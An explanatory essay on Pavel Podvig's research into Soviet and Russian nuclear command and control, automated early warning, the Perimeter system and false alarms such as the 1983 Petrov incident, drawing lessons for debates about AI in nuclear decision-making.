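# Pavel Podvig on automation and AI in nuclear decision-making

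## Who Podvig is and what he has said about AI

Pavel Podvig is a physicist by training and an independent analyst of nuclear weapons who works from Geneva. He mainly studies the Soviet and Russian arsenal, including the systems for detecting an attack and ordering a response. These systems are part of nuclear command and control, which consists of the people, procedures and equipment through which a state decides on, authorises and transmits an order to use nuclear weapons. Computers were already processing satellite data and raising alarms in these systems in the early 1980s, and governments and researchers now disagree about how much of the work artificial intelligence should take on. Podvig's only known public contribution explicitly about AI in this debate is a talk from May 2019. His work is relevant mainly because he has spent more than two decades documenting an older kind of automation,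 how it failed, and how the officers on duty responded.

### Career and publications

Podvig graduated from the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology in 1988 and taught general physics there until 2001. In 1991 he joined its Center for Arms Control Studies. His profile at Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) describes the Moscow centre as the first independent research organisation in Russia to work on the technical side of disarmament. There he led the project that produced *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a reference work he edited. It came out in Russian in 1998 and from MIT Press in 2001, and he still cites its pages on command procedures and early warning.

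According to his online curriculum vitae, which has entries up to January 2026, Podvig has directed the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, which runs the website RussianForces.org, since 1995. He has been a senior researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) since 2012, and he works with Princeton University's Program on Science and Global Security, where he co-edits the journal *Science & Global Security*. He was a research associate at Stanford from 2004 to 2010 and remains an affiliate there. *The limits of nuclear threats* (2026), which he posted on 26 November, is about the international reaction to Russia's nuclear rhetoric over Ukraine.

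His writing on warning and accidental launch is a fairly small part of this output. He wrote "False Alarm, Nuclear Danger" with Geoffrey Forden and Theodore Postol for *IEEE Spectrum* in 2000, followed by a history of the Russian early-warning system in 2002 and a paper on reducing the risk of accidental launch in 2006. His fullest recent statement is a working paper, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), the only one of the twelve items in his *2025 Archives* with false alarms as its subject. Most of the others concern arms control, fissile materials and verification. UNIDIR's staff page, *Pavel Podvig*, lists much the same fields as his expertise, but not AI.

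### The 2019 talk

Podvig gave a talk called *Nuclear command and control and AI* in New York at a workshop on machine learning, autonomy and nuclear risk, which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the EastWest Institute held on 8–9 May 2019. His website lists the title, event and date but has no slides or text, so what he argued there is unknown.

The organisers' publications do not fill the gap. SIPRI (2019) reported that the workshop was the last of four and brought together more than 25 academic, diplomatic, legal, military and technical experts from eleven countries. Its notice names no speakers other than the three people who led the event. In the project's final report, *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, published a year later, Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020) thank the workshop experts as a group and take sole responsibility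 for the views expressed. The report includes short accounts of past false alarms and of Soviet automatic retaliation, subjects Podvig had written about for years. That overlap is suggestive at most, and it would be wrong to attribute any passage of the report to him.

A search of his publications, the news and the research literature found no other direct statement by him on AI. He may have made others, since he gives press interviews and a remark in one could easily go unnoticed. Still, AI is clearly not a major subject for him. His website lists 235 presentations, and its twenty most used tags include "accidents" but not AI. The selected talks in his curriculum vitae do not include the New York one.

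On the present record, any claim about Podvig's views on AI is thus an inference from what he has written about warning systems and human judgement. The inference is weak because the Soviet equipment he describes ran on programmed algorithms, whereas most of the present debate concerns machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data. The two may fail in different ways. The 2025 paper never mentions AI, so Podvig does not make the connection there.

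Writers on AI still draw on the same history. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green cite the *IEEE Spectrum* article in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) when discussing autonomous systems and nuclear risk. In August 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz, writing in War on the Rocks, pointed to a Soviet system they call "Dead Hand or Perimeter" as a precedent for automating launch decisions. Its value as a precedent depends on what the Soviet Union built and how it meant to use it, which Podvig has studied.

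### Three answers to the question of when to launch

A state that fears a missile attack has to decide in advance how long it will wait before firing back. Podvig's work focuses on three possible answers.

- **Launch on warning** is launching missiles on early-warning data alone, before any attacking warhead has exploded. The data come from the early-warning system, meaning the satellites and radars, with their computers and command centres, that detect missile launches and report an attack.
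- **Launch under attack**, as Podvig uses the term, is launching after the first nuclear explosions on home territory are detected but while the attack is still under way. American writers often use the phrase more loosely, for a launch before anything has landed.
- **Deep second strike** is absorbing an attack in full and retaliating afterwards with the forces that survive. Podvig also calls it retaliation after a ride-out.

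These postures differ in how much a leader must trust a machine. With launch on warning, the sensors and their software provide all the evidence of an attack, and nothing later in the procedure will correct their errors. With launch under attack, the sensors help the state prepare, and the explosions themselves provide the proof. For a state committed to a deep second strike, an alarm is useful, but the decision does not depend on it.

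According to Podvig, the Soviet Union opted for a deep second strike after a high-level review in the second half of the 1960s, and began to move towards launch under attack in the early 1980s. Its system could technically have supported launch on warning too, but he argues that this was never the primary option and would have been extremely risky, because of geography and the forces the Soviet leaders expected to survive.

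### From alarm to launch order

The 2025 paper describes the Soviet procedure from beginning to end. Much of the account is based on a 2003 book by Valery Yarynich, a veteran of the Soviet missile forces, and Podvig qualifies his claims where the evidence is thin.

In peacetime the combat systems were physically incapable of executing a launch order, and any order sent would not have reached the missiles. The political and military leadership first had to issue what Podvig calls the preliminary command, which connects the launch system so that a launch order can be sent. In a crisis the General Staff, the central military command, could probably raise the forces' readiness on its own initiative, but it could not issue the preliminary command without the leadership's authorisation.

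If a satellite or radar picked up what looked like an attack, the early-warning system would generate an alarm and assign it a threat level, such as "a single target", "a group of targets" or "a massive launch". A report of a satellite detection went from the satellite division's command centre, at Serpukhov-15 in the Kaluga region, to the command post of the early-warning army, then to the main command centre of the Air Defense Forces, and finally to the command centre of the General Staff, the only one of these with the authority to start the launch procedure.

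It is uncertain how much each of these centres had to check an alarm before sending it on. Podvig thinks the early-warning army, the Air Defense Forces, or both may have had to evaluate and confirm an alarm before the General Staff saw it, which would have let an officer stop a false alarm on its way up. He thinks it also possible that the gravest alarms, such as a massive launch, went up automatically and the lower centres evaluated them afterwards, in which case an officer could only have sent a correction. His reconstruction of the best-known Soviet false alarm, in September 1983, suggests that at least some alarms went up automatically.

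Once the General Staff's command centre had received and validated the alarm, its duty officer would contact the leadership over Kavkaz, a dedicated secure network that set up a conference call. The participants are believed to have included the General Secretary of the Communist Party (today, the president), the minister of defence and the chief of the General Staff. Podvig says there is no reliable information on exactly who had to take part, but he is almost certain that the General Secretary could not order a launch alone.

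If the people on the call agreed, they would use their portable terminals, the "nuclear suitcases" known as Cheget, to send the preliminary command. In Podvig's account, this command only makes a launch possible, though popular accounts can easily mistake it for the start of a war. Because the command launches nothing, he considers the threshold for issuing it "not prohibitively high". Leaders could respond to an ambiguous alarm without committing themselves to a launch, but they might also send the command on evidence that would never have justified one, leaving the system one order away from firing.

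Yarynich describes the same step as a combination of a permission and a direct command, and uses "preliminary command" for a different order that raises the forces' alert level. A reader who goes from one author to the other can easily mistake a report of an erroneous alert for a report that someone had unlocked the missiles.

After the preliminary command, the procedure called for the General Staff to wait for positive confirmation of an attack. The designers expected this would typically be the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The leadership could issue the launch order only after that confirmation, and it could still decide not to. Podvig writes, based on an interview with Gennady Khromov about the history of the Soviet strategic forces, that Soviet leaders might have held back after a single missile launch or even a single nuclear explosion, presumably taking it for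 an accident.

The preliminary command also authorised at least one reserve command post to issue the launch order if explosions had occurred and both the leadership and the General Staff's central post were lost. It is unknown how much freedom the reserve post's operators would have had.

All this describes the Soviet Union. Podvig warns that today's procedure "may be different in some respects", and Russia's published doctrine of 2020 and 2024 now mentions a response based on data about an incoming attack. He thinks the basic operations have probably stayed the same, because the considerations that led Soviet planners to a delayed response still apply. His argument is reasonable, but it should carry less weight than his account of the Soviet period because he is judging a secret system from the outside.

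### Where a machine could enter

"AI in nuclear command and control" can refer to at least six jobs along this path. Soviet engineers had already at least partly automated several of them. The table's middle column follows Podvig, while the right-hand column is inference that does not come from him.

| Job | In the Soviet system | What AI might do |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a launch | Satellites and radars supplied the data; computers processed the satellite data automatically | Pick out faint or unusual launches from background noise |
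| Classifying it as an attack | The system assigned a threat level; satellite operators could also look at the sensor picture | Estimate how likely it is that the signals amount to a real attack |
| Passing the alarm upward | Some alarms apparently went up the chain automatically | Merge reports from several sensors and decide which are urgent |
| Advising leaders | Officials conferred by secure call; the account mentions no machine adviser | Summarise the situation, predict the enemy's next move, propose options |
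| Issuing the order | People decided; the leadership did not take up a proposal for automatic launch | Order a launch without a human decision |
| Transmitting it to missiles | Several channels, among them Perimeter, a backup system whose command rockets broadcast launch orders | Find a working route when links are down |

Public agreement is strongest on keeping the launch order in human hands. Shanahan (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that Presidents Xi and Biden agreed in November 2024 that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or executing a nuclear launch. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast said former heads of US Strategic Command share this conviction, but added that this "isn't really the issue", because AI is already moving into threat identification and decision support. Boulanin and colleagues also saw possible uses from early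 warning to weapon delivery, and expected adoption to be slow and steady.

Podvig's sequence helps show why the earlier jobs matter even if a person always gives the final order. The leaders on the Kavkaz call would have known only what the warning system and the officers along the chain had told them. If software detects the launch, classifies it, forwards the alarm and also drafts the advice, the person making the final decision may have very little independent information. The danger depends on the posture. Under launch on warning, a classifier's mistake could lead to a launch. If the procedure requires waiting for explosions, the same mistake could lead at most to the preliminary command, provided everyone follows the procedure.

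## Soviet design records and the rejection of automatic launch

Soviet planners decided in 1969 how far to trust a warning system, before they had much of one. The few radars then in service belonged to missile-defence projects. Engineers later designed the command system around that decision. Podvig reconstructs this history largely from the papers of Vitalii Kataev and from interviews, above all with Gennady Khromov, an official of the commission that oversaw Soviet weapons programmes. Kataev advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry from 1974 to 1990 and kept copies of official documents along with his own notes. His papers are strongest on technical matters such as silos, warheads and accuracy. Podvig relies more on participants' recollections, some given thirty years later, for the leaders' intentions and the rules of the launch procedure.

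### Why the planners chose to wait

At the end of the 1960s the Soviet Union had about 1,000 light UR-100 missiles and 200 heavy R-36s, in silos that a nearby nuclear explosion would easily have crushed. In *In defense of silo-based ICBMs* (2021), Podvig writes that the military's main option was apparently to strike first, since such a fragile force could do little else. The argument over what to build next became known as the "small civil war". Andrei Grechko, the defence minister, wanted to keep large numbers of simple missiles and the option of pre-emption. His opponents, among them the party secretary Dmitry Ustinov, wanted hardened silos and a strategy of retaliation. After more than a year of work, a commission under the mathematician Mstislav Keldysh recommended a deep second strike, which the Defence Council confirmed in July 1969.

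The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* describes a 1968 Defence Ministry study which found that Moscow could not win a nuclear war even by striking first. It also reports that virtually all the officials interviewed told their American questioners they had believed the United States was preparing a first strike. Soviet officials still settled on a posture that meant absorbing such a strike, so complacency about the United States does not explain their choice.

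They could do so because enough missiles would survive an American first strike. American missiles of the 1970s were too inaccurate to destroy most hardened silos, so the Soviet hardening programme did not have to be very ambitious. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, used Kataev's figures to show that in 1979 only 334 of 1,398 silos could withstand a pressure of 100 atmospheres, while 580 could withstand no more than 10. Even so, the Soviet Union could expect about 300 missiles to survive, more than 200 of them carrying several warheads each.

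Geography also discouraged a quick response. The United States had radars far forward of its territory. The Soviet Union did not, and in 1969 it had no early-warning satellites either. In *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, Podvig (2006) worked out the effect of geography for the forces of the mid-2000s. In most scenarios, the United States would have confirmation of an attack from both satellites and radars 20 to 25 minutes before the first impact. Russia might detect nothing until about 20 minutes before impact, and might wait for confirmation from a second source until only 15 or even 10 minutes were left.

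Podvig's accounts differ on whether planners considered launch on warning at this stage. In 2021 he wrote that the option "was not considered at all"; in the 2025 paper he writes that planners considered and rejected it. The posture is the same in both accounts, but if planners never considered the option, the 1969 decision is not evidence that Soviet leaders weighed launching on a machine's alarm against a delayed response and preferred delay.

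A later note on mobile missiles, from Kataev's papers, shows how small a surviving force the Soviet Union was prepared to accept. The note is undated, but Podvig (2021), who translated it in *A note on mobile missiles*, places it between 1988 and 1990. The Soviet Union then had 267 mobile launchers, 24 on trains and 243 on trucks. Each train-based missile carried ten warheads, and each truck-based missile carried one. According to Podvig, the military expected only about 15 percent of the mobile launchers to survive an attack and calculated that these could destroy 80 targets in the United States. He had earlier guessed that the figure of 80 assumed the survival of one train with three missiles and about 50 truck-based missiles. Those would carry 80 warheads, but they make up nearer 20 percent of the launchers, so how the military reached its estimate remains uncertain. The note also gives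 a goal of 200 targets, which Podvig calls arbitrary because he sees no way that 200 would deter better than 80. A government that considers retaliation on this scale sufficient has little reason to launch at the first alarm to save the rest of its missiles.

The surviving missiles would be useless if no order reached them. A team from the Leningrad Polytechnic Institute won the competition to design a new command system and worked largely from first principles, asking questions such as how the system's reliability would change if one person or four had to authorise a launch. The designers also set a criterion that an unauthorised launch should be about as probable as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Podvig's source for this is an October 2002 interview with Khromov, and he gives no number for the probability. The criterion was a design target, not a measured result, and it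 applied only to launches that nobody had properly ordered. It did not cover a valid order that leaders gave because of false sensor data. Citing it as a precedent for the safety of AI in early warning would therefore be a mistake, though this is an inference and not a point Podvig makes.

By the early 1980s, more accurate American missiles were undermining the assumption that enough silos would survive. The Soviet Union responded by preparing for launch under attack, which meant building missiles that could fly out of silos while warheads were exploding around them. Nuclear tests in the late 1970s had shown that electronic components were the weak point, and engineers spent years redesigning the guidance systems with hardened parts that performed worse and failed more often. Podvig thinks the expense was "definitely worth it" compared with the consequences of a mistaken launch on warning.

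### Perimeter and the reserve command post

The reserve command posts and backup channels such as Perimeter existed because the first explosions might kill the people who were supposed to give the launch order. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter of the 2001 book that Podvig edited, gives the most detailed sequence, and his 2025 paper gives the same main conditions.

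1. The leadership authorises a reserve post in advance, probably when it issues the preliminary command.
2. The post establishes that it has lost contact with the leadership and, in the 2025 version, that the General Staff's central post has gone too.
3. Seismic and other detectors record nuclear explosions on national territory.
4. The reserve post may now issue a launch order, using its own authorisation codes.
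5. Command rockets take off and broadcast the order and the codes over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes.
6. Missiles in silos pick up the signal and can fire without any action by their regimental crews. Submarines and bombers probably receive it through relay stations, or perhaps directly.

Kataev's tables list just six of these command rockets from 1984 onwards.

Much of this was automatic. Equipment monitored communications, detected explosions, transmitted the order and fired the silo missiles. Podvig also describes a high degree of automation in Signal-M, a separate system for commanding the missile force. Soviet planners evidently had no general objection to using machines in nuclear command and were willing to remove crews entirely from the last stage.

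Much of the confusion about Perimeter arose because missiles could launch without their crews. Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command whose work Podvig often used, wrote that the command rockets could launch virtually the whole Russian missile force without human intervention. When a reader raised this in the comments under *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), Podvig answered that Blair was mixing up separate things. He wrote that individual missiles could fire without their crews, but that this had little or nothing to do with an automatic decision to retaliate. In Podvig's account, a person still had to start the process by giving the order.

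Podvig does not say how much Perimeter's officers could decide. He argues only that, because the system never ran in an automatic mode, someone in the chain would still have had to assess the overall situation. The officers may have been free to refuse, or they may have had standing instructions to transmit the order as soon as the conditions were met, which would have left them almost nothing to decide. The Soviet evidence therefore does not prove that human control worked in Perimeter. The same caution would apply to an AI system whose operator merely confirms its output, although Podvig does not draw that parallel himself.

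### The proposal for automatic launch

The 2001 chapter also describes an earlier plan for Perimeter that does deserve the name Dead Hand. The supreme commander could have activated the system at the first signs of an attack. If the Perimeter command post then received no order to stop within a set period, the rockets would have taken off automatically and broadcast the launch order. A leader who was unsure about an alarm could have switched the system on and cancelled it if the alarm proved false. If he had died in the meantime, retaliation would still have followed.

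According to the chapter, the planners dropped this version because the countdown might be impossible to stop. The plan treated silence as a sign that the leaders were dead, but a broken link or a faulty receiver would also have produced silence. A false alarm followed by a communications failure could have started a war that nobody had ordered.

The idea was still around in 1985, when Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee's department for military industry, complained in an internal document that a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system" was not getting enough attention. The top command would have activated the system in a crisis, "with a notification to the adversary". Podvig was struck by the resemblance to Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which a doomsday machine fails to deter anyone because its builders have kept it secret. He presumes that the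 notification was meant to discourage a strike on the leadership. He concludes that the proposal lacked sufficient support and that the command system never operated this way.

Belyakov's complaint is good evidence that no fully automatic system existed in 1985, since a man in his position is unlikely to have lobbied for something the country already had. It is weaker evidence of motive, because he was complaining of neglect, and officials can neglect a proposal for budgetary or bureaucratic reasons as easily as out of fear of an accident. The safety explanation comes from the 2001 chapter. According to its notes, there was almost no information about Russian command and control, and Blair's 1995 book was the fullest source. Podvig's claim that the Soviet Union did not build the automatic version is therefore better supported than any explanation of why.

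Popular accounts often disagree with Podvig. The Moscow Times (2020) treated Perimeter and Dead Hand as two names for one system that would launch missiles automatically. Others are closer to his version. In Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*, duty officers in a deep bunker launch the command rockets once they have permission, seismic evidence of an attack and no working communications. These articles are too far from the original sources to be strong evidence for either version.

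Statements by Russian officials raise a more serious question, because they concern the present. A former chief of the Strategic Rocket Forces said in November 2018 that Russia had modernised Perimeter, and two years later President Putin told officials to keep upgrading nuclear command and control, however advanced it already was. Neither statement indicates whether the launch order is automatic. Modernisation could mean new radios and rockets, but it could also mean a different trigger, which documents from the 1980s cannot rule out.

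### How Podvig's reading changed

Podvig's account of when Soviet leaders would launch has changed. In the 2025 paper, they are expected to wait for explosions, whereas in the 2001 chapter the main Soviet option is a "counterstrike or launch-on-warning strike". The chapter says the supreme commander could order a launch only after the early-warning system had transmitted a "missile attack" signal, which normally required detection by satellites and confirmation by radars. Explosions are a condition there for a launch by the reserve post, acting without the leaders.

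Podvig's view of launch on warning shifted gradually, with at least one reversal. In *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, Podvig (2002) argued that early warning had only a limited role in Soviet operations, but said the integrated network planned in 1972 could support launch on warning. In *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch*, Podvig (2003) wrote that Moscow had never considered launch on warning its primary option and that the system was never intended to provide a genuine capability for it. In the 2006 paper, he ruled out launch on warning in peacetime but thought Russia seemed to have the option in a crisis, and called this "most certainly the primary mission" of its early-warning system. By 2008 he described a force built to retaliate during or after an attack, and since 2019 he has stressed that the launch order itself had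 to wait for explosions.

Part of the change comes from translation. The Russian phrase *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* is often translated as "launch on warning". Khromov, who had written corrections into a copy of the book's Russian edition, explained that it meant a launch after some warheads had landed. A launch before any impact was called *vstrechnyy udar*. Podvig accepted the correction and acknowledged that the book had taken much of its vocabulary from the American debate. The "main option" of 2001 may therefore be the later launch under attack, mislabeled in English.

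Translation cannot explain why the two accounts conflict over the trigger, though. One describes a signal from satellites and radars and the other a nuclear explosion, and these are different evidence of an attack, whatever the strike that follows is called. The Khromov interviews that Podvig cites did not settle the matter at once. They date from 2002, and in 2006 he wrote that Russia could launch on warning in a crisis.

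Kataev's papers give only limited support to Podvig's view that launch on warning was no part of Soviet planning. Podvig takes the note on mobile missiles to confirm this view because it mentions only two kinds of strike, a deep second strike and *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar*, but the note supports him only if Khromov's definition of the second term is right. The 2003 book by Yarynich, the missile-forces veteran, is better support, and Podvig also cites it for the rule that the General Staff would wait for explosions.

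Other specialists have continued to describe a quicker response. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, named launch on warning as one of three types of strike that emerged from the Cold War. In *Stabilizing Decisions*, Dvorkin (2015) urged the Russian and American presidents to give up such strikes, which he described as based on information from early-warning systems. Because he specifies what triggers the launch, a mistranslated term does not explain his disagreement with Podvig. Blair and Panofsky (2007) wrote that warning crews on both sides had three minutes to reach a preliminary conclusion about a possible attack. That deadline is easier to reconcile with Podvig's account, because leaders who wait for explosions before launching may still need a fast assessment to issue the preliminary command in time.

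On balance, Podvig's later reading is the more convincing account of what Soviet procedure was supposed to be. It fits the geography, the money spent on missiles that could fly through an attack, and the testimony of two well-placed witnesses. It is a much less reliable prediction of what frightened leaders would have done with a system that could technically have launched on warning.

### Automation as a way to make threats believable

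Belyakov's wish to notify the adversary anticipated an argument that is being made again about AI. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) note that a nuclear threat against a state able to retaliate is hard to believe because carrying it out would be irrational, and that the norm against using nuclear weapons makes it even harder to believe. If a computer will carry out the threat, the adversary can no longer count on a leader to reconsider.

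Schwartz and Horowitz tested the effect of automating a nuclear threat in a survey experiment with British members of parliament and the British public. In the scenario, Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on NATO countries that came to Estonia's aid. Respondents found the threat more credible when Russia had automated it, and were more willing to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz present this as a danger because it gives governments a reason to build such systems, but they note that Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued for an American dead hand as a deterrent.

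Podvig has published no known reply, so applying his evidence to this argument requires inference. The Soviet case does not refute the survey result. The Soviet Union did not build or announce the automatic version, and it kept Perimeter itself secret, so no one can tell how Washington would have reacted. Schwartz and Horowitz describe Perimeter as a system that would pass launch authority to a lower-level official, which is close to Podvig's account. Because Perimeter would delegate the decision to another person, it is a poor precedent for giving that decision to a machine.

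The Soviet decision is more informative about whether a state needs automation to deter. Soviet leaders feared a disarming first strike and had very little warning time, so they had about as strong a case for automatic retaliation as any government is likely to have. They relied instead on hardened silos, reserve posts and command rockets. This made sense because an enemy will readily believe that a country under nuclear attack wants to retaliate, but may doubt that it still can. The Soviet record doesn't show whether automation would help with coercion like the threat over Estonia. There, Russia would be threatening to start a nuclear war, and having more surviving missiles wouldn't make that threat easier to believe.

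Soviet leaders wanted to be able to hold back even after a first explosion, and an automatic system gains credibility by taking that freedom away. If leaders can stop the system, an adversary may still gamble that they will. If they cannot, a false alarm may be enough to set it off. The British respondents had to accept that the automation was real, but a government facing such a threat would have to judge whether someone in Moscow had kept a way to stop the system. Moscow would have good reason to keep one and deny it.

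## False alarms and the part played by human judgement

Soviet warning equipment produced false alarms fairly often, so officers had to decide whether to believe it. Podvig's 2025 paper describes five incidents in which a machine, or a person using one, produced a false alarm or a false order. There is no evidence that the leadership issued the preliminary command in any of them.

### Errors in the 1970s

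In the mid-1970s a technical malfunction generated an order for combat alert and sent it to command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces, the service that operates the land-based missiles. The order apparently reached about thirty centres, from the central post down to the divisions. Only one, at division level, put its unit on alert. Officers at all the others recognised the order as a mistake and did not follow the standard procedure. Podvig does not count this as a true accident, and he does not explain how the officers recognised the mistake. The outcome is reassuring only because the order was false. A command that wanted guaranteed retaliation could have seen the same result as a reason to rely less on its officers.

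Human error caused a false alarm on 13 January 1978. A senior party official was visiting an early-warning radar site in the Far East, and the unit's commander demonstrated the system by running its combat computer in training mode, without telling the division or the army above him. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the resulting alarm went to every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army's command centre called it off about seven minutes before the projected impact. By then, leaders who meant to launch before impact would have had to be very close to a decision.

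A similar error occurred in March 1979, when operators were using the trajectory of an American missile for calibration and the system processed it as real. Podvig does not say who noticed the error or how far the alarm was passed on. No one activated the procedure for a retaliatory launch in response to either alarm.

### The satellite alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, the command centre for the Oko early-warning satellites. The military had formally accepted the system for service only nine months earlier. A computer algorithm indicated that a satellite had detected a missile launch from the United States. Within a few minutes it had registered several more launches, enough to produce a "missile attack" warning.

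Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, offered a physical explanation, which they called a guess. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was almost 32,000 km up and viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle, which its designers had chosen so that the atmosphere would absorb unwanted sunlight. Near the autumn equinox, however, the satellite, the sun and the missile base at Malmstrom in Montana fell into line, and high clouds there could have reflected sunlight into the infrared sensors. The reflections would have resembled the hot gas from a rocket. On this account, the count rose to five missiles as different clouds caught the light. The explanation fits a high-level Soviet commission's reported finding that the software had misprocessed the signal in difficult lighting.

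The alarm went automatically to the early-warning army and apparently on to the General Staff. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and the software and found no malfunction. The check would probably not have exposed this kind of error, because the fault lay in how the software interpreted an unusual scene. The crew also looked at the picture from the satellite's sensors and saw no launch. Petrov then reported to the army command centre that the alarm was false.

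By his own account, he had other reasons for doubt. He thought a surprise attack unlikely even in such a tense period, and he did not believe the United States would start a war with a handful of missiles. The system was new and known to give false alarms. In a 2022 post for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, Podvig adds that the satellites' designers "took particular pride" in having computers, not people, make the assessment. It therefore took courage for an officer to call the next command centre and insist that the computer was wrong.

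*The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a sceptical article from the Russian research organisation PIR Center, points out that Petrov's account varied. In some interviews he said it helped him decide that the operators watching the sensor picture had not seen a launch, while in others he said he had been forbidden to use their information. The article also quotes a retired general, Vasily Lata, who says the satellites were still on trial and not yet part of the control loop. That is hard to reconcile with their formal acceptance in December 1982, or with Podvig's evidence that the alarm travelled up the chain. Podvig sees no reason to doubt Petrov's account.

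A more important error appears in a common retelling, repeated by the Council on Foreign Relations, in which Petrov did not pass the warning on to his superiors. If Podvig is right, they already had the warning, and Petrov sent a second message contradicting it. In a system designed with a human check, the person therefore needs a quick way to dispute an automatic alarm after it has gone out, as well as the nerve to do so.

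### Did Petrov prevent a war?

Podvig thinks Petrov deserves the praise he has received but probably did not prevent a nuclear war. If Petrov had stayed silent, three higher command centres would still have had to assess the alarm. If all three had believed it, the worst likely outcome would have been the preliminary command. Since no missiles were coming, there would have been no explosions, which were needed to confirm an attack, and nobody would have ordered a launch.

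The first step of this argument is less secure than Podvig originally suggested. In 2022 he was certain that someone would have recognised the alarm as false; by 2025 he called it likely. The later wording is better because all three command centres would have been assessing the same satellite alarm, and it is unclear whether the higher ones could see the picture that Petrov's crew used. Ground radars would have shown nothing, but they could have given at most about 15 minutes' warning of a real attack, so the lack of a radar detection would have meant little at first.

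Podvig's argument is also easier to defend if Petrov had stayed silent than if he had confirmed the alarm. His confirmation would have given the officers above him less reason to question the computer's warning. Podvig concedes that nobody knows what would have happened in either case. He is confident that there would have been no launch, mainly because the General Staff had to wait for explosions.

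Bruce Blair thought the danger was much greater. In his view, Soviet leaders who heard that an attack was under way and had only a couple of minutes to decide would have chosen to retaliate. He believed that by 1983 the whole Soviet system expected an attack and was ready to respond very quickly.

Blair (1993), in *The logic of accidental nuclear war*, argued that vulnerable command systems had led both superpowers to adopt launch on warning while relying on early warning of questionable quality. Blair (2014) dismissed stable deterrence based on second-strike retaliation as a Cold War "fiction", because either side could kill the other's key decision-makers or cut them off from their forces. If he was right, a leader who waited for explosions to confirm an attack risked losing the ability to respond.

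The date of the alarm lends this argument some support. Kataev's tables list Perimeter's command rockets only from 1984, so in September 1983 the leaders may not yet have had the backup that would have made it safer to wait. Blair's documentary evidence is less direct, because the declassified studies he cites to show how easy decapitation would be are about a Soviet strike on the American leadership. They cannot establish how Soviet leaders planned to respond to a warning.

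The earlier alarms support Podvig's view. In 1978, an alarm showing a full missile attack reached the General Staff, and nobody activated the launch procedure. According to a semi-official Russian history that Podvig cites, alarms reached the General Staff's command post fairly regularly, and officers there had evidently learned that an alarm could be wrong. Podvig also finds no evidence that the General Staff considered acting on the 1983 alarm, but the archive is so thin that this is only weak evidence that it didn't.

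The National Security Archive (2018) gives each man some support. It finds no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent in response to Able Archer 83, the NATO exercise held later that autumn, but ample documentation that the confrontation had raised the risk of war through miscalculation. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had made reporting on Western plans for a first strike its agents' main objective.

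Podvig and Blair are partly arguing about different moments. Blair predicts what the leaders would have done after hearing that an attack was under way. Podvig doubts that this alarm would have reached them as a credible attack, and he thinks the procedure gave them a step they could take short of launching. Podvig has the better case about what was likely to happen that night. But Soviet leaders are not known to have ever had to respond to a false alarm that their own officers believed, so how they would have behaved under that pressure is unknown.

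In a 2000 article, Podvig, Forden and Postol called the incident "all but disastrous" and wrote that it was unclear what launch arrangements were in force at the time. In 2025 Podvig wrote that the danger had been "somewhat exaggerated". This follows from his changed reading of Soviet launch procedure, so anyone who rejects that reading has reason to prefer the earlier judgement.

### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

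The country's leader is said to have taken part in only one of the five incidents, which happened after the Soviet Union collapsed. On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a Black Brant XII rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. It flew towards the North Pole and reached a height of about 1,500 km, which brought it into view of the Russian early-warning radar near Olenegorsk. The radar detected it, and by all indications the system generated an alarm. Word of the launch reached a command centre in Moscow.

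Accounts of what happened next conflict. The news agency Interfax reported that Russian missile defences had shot the rocket down, then withdrew the story about an hour later. Russia had no missile defences in the region. The next day President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his Cheget terminal to confer with the military during the incident. Podvig thinks this is probably untrue. No disinterested source with knowledge of the matter has confirmed it, and Podvig cites a 2014 message from Blair as some evidence that officials demonstrated the terminal to Yeltsin the day after the launch.

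In a chapter of Borrie, Caughley and Wan's *Understanding Nuclear Weapon Risks* (2017), Podvig concluded that officers had apparently resolved the alarm before it reached President Yeltsin. Even if Yeltsin did join a call, there is no account of him and the military leaders issuing the preliminary command.

The radar had correctly detected a rocket. Norway had given notice of the launch, but the radar's operators probably never received it, and the rocket was much larger than any previously fired from the site. A better detection algorithm might not have helped, because the operators lacked information from outside the warning system.

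### Why people doubted the alarms

Podvig names three things that helped keep false alarms from becoming disasters. He puts the retaliatory posture first.

The second was the expectation that a nuclear war would follow a long crisis or a conventional war. The Soviet Union did not keep armed bombers in the air, partly because it expected to have time to prepare. Officers could also dismiss an alarm that came without such a build-up, as Petrov did even in the autumn of 1983, when relations with the United States were very bad. This protection depends on the political situation, and in a real crisis, judging an alarm by its context could make a false one more believable. Podvig considers false alarms more dangerous in a crisis, and wrote in 2025 that hostility between Russia and the United States was more intense than at any time since the Cuban Missile Crisis.

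The third was the equipment's poor reputation. Computers and communications broke down, and natural phenomena caused misleading readings from radars and satellites. Operators knew this and tended to treat an ambiguous signal as a malfunction. Podvig writes that their role "extended beyond processing information" and that they also assessed the broader context and judged whether to trust the information.

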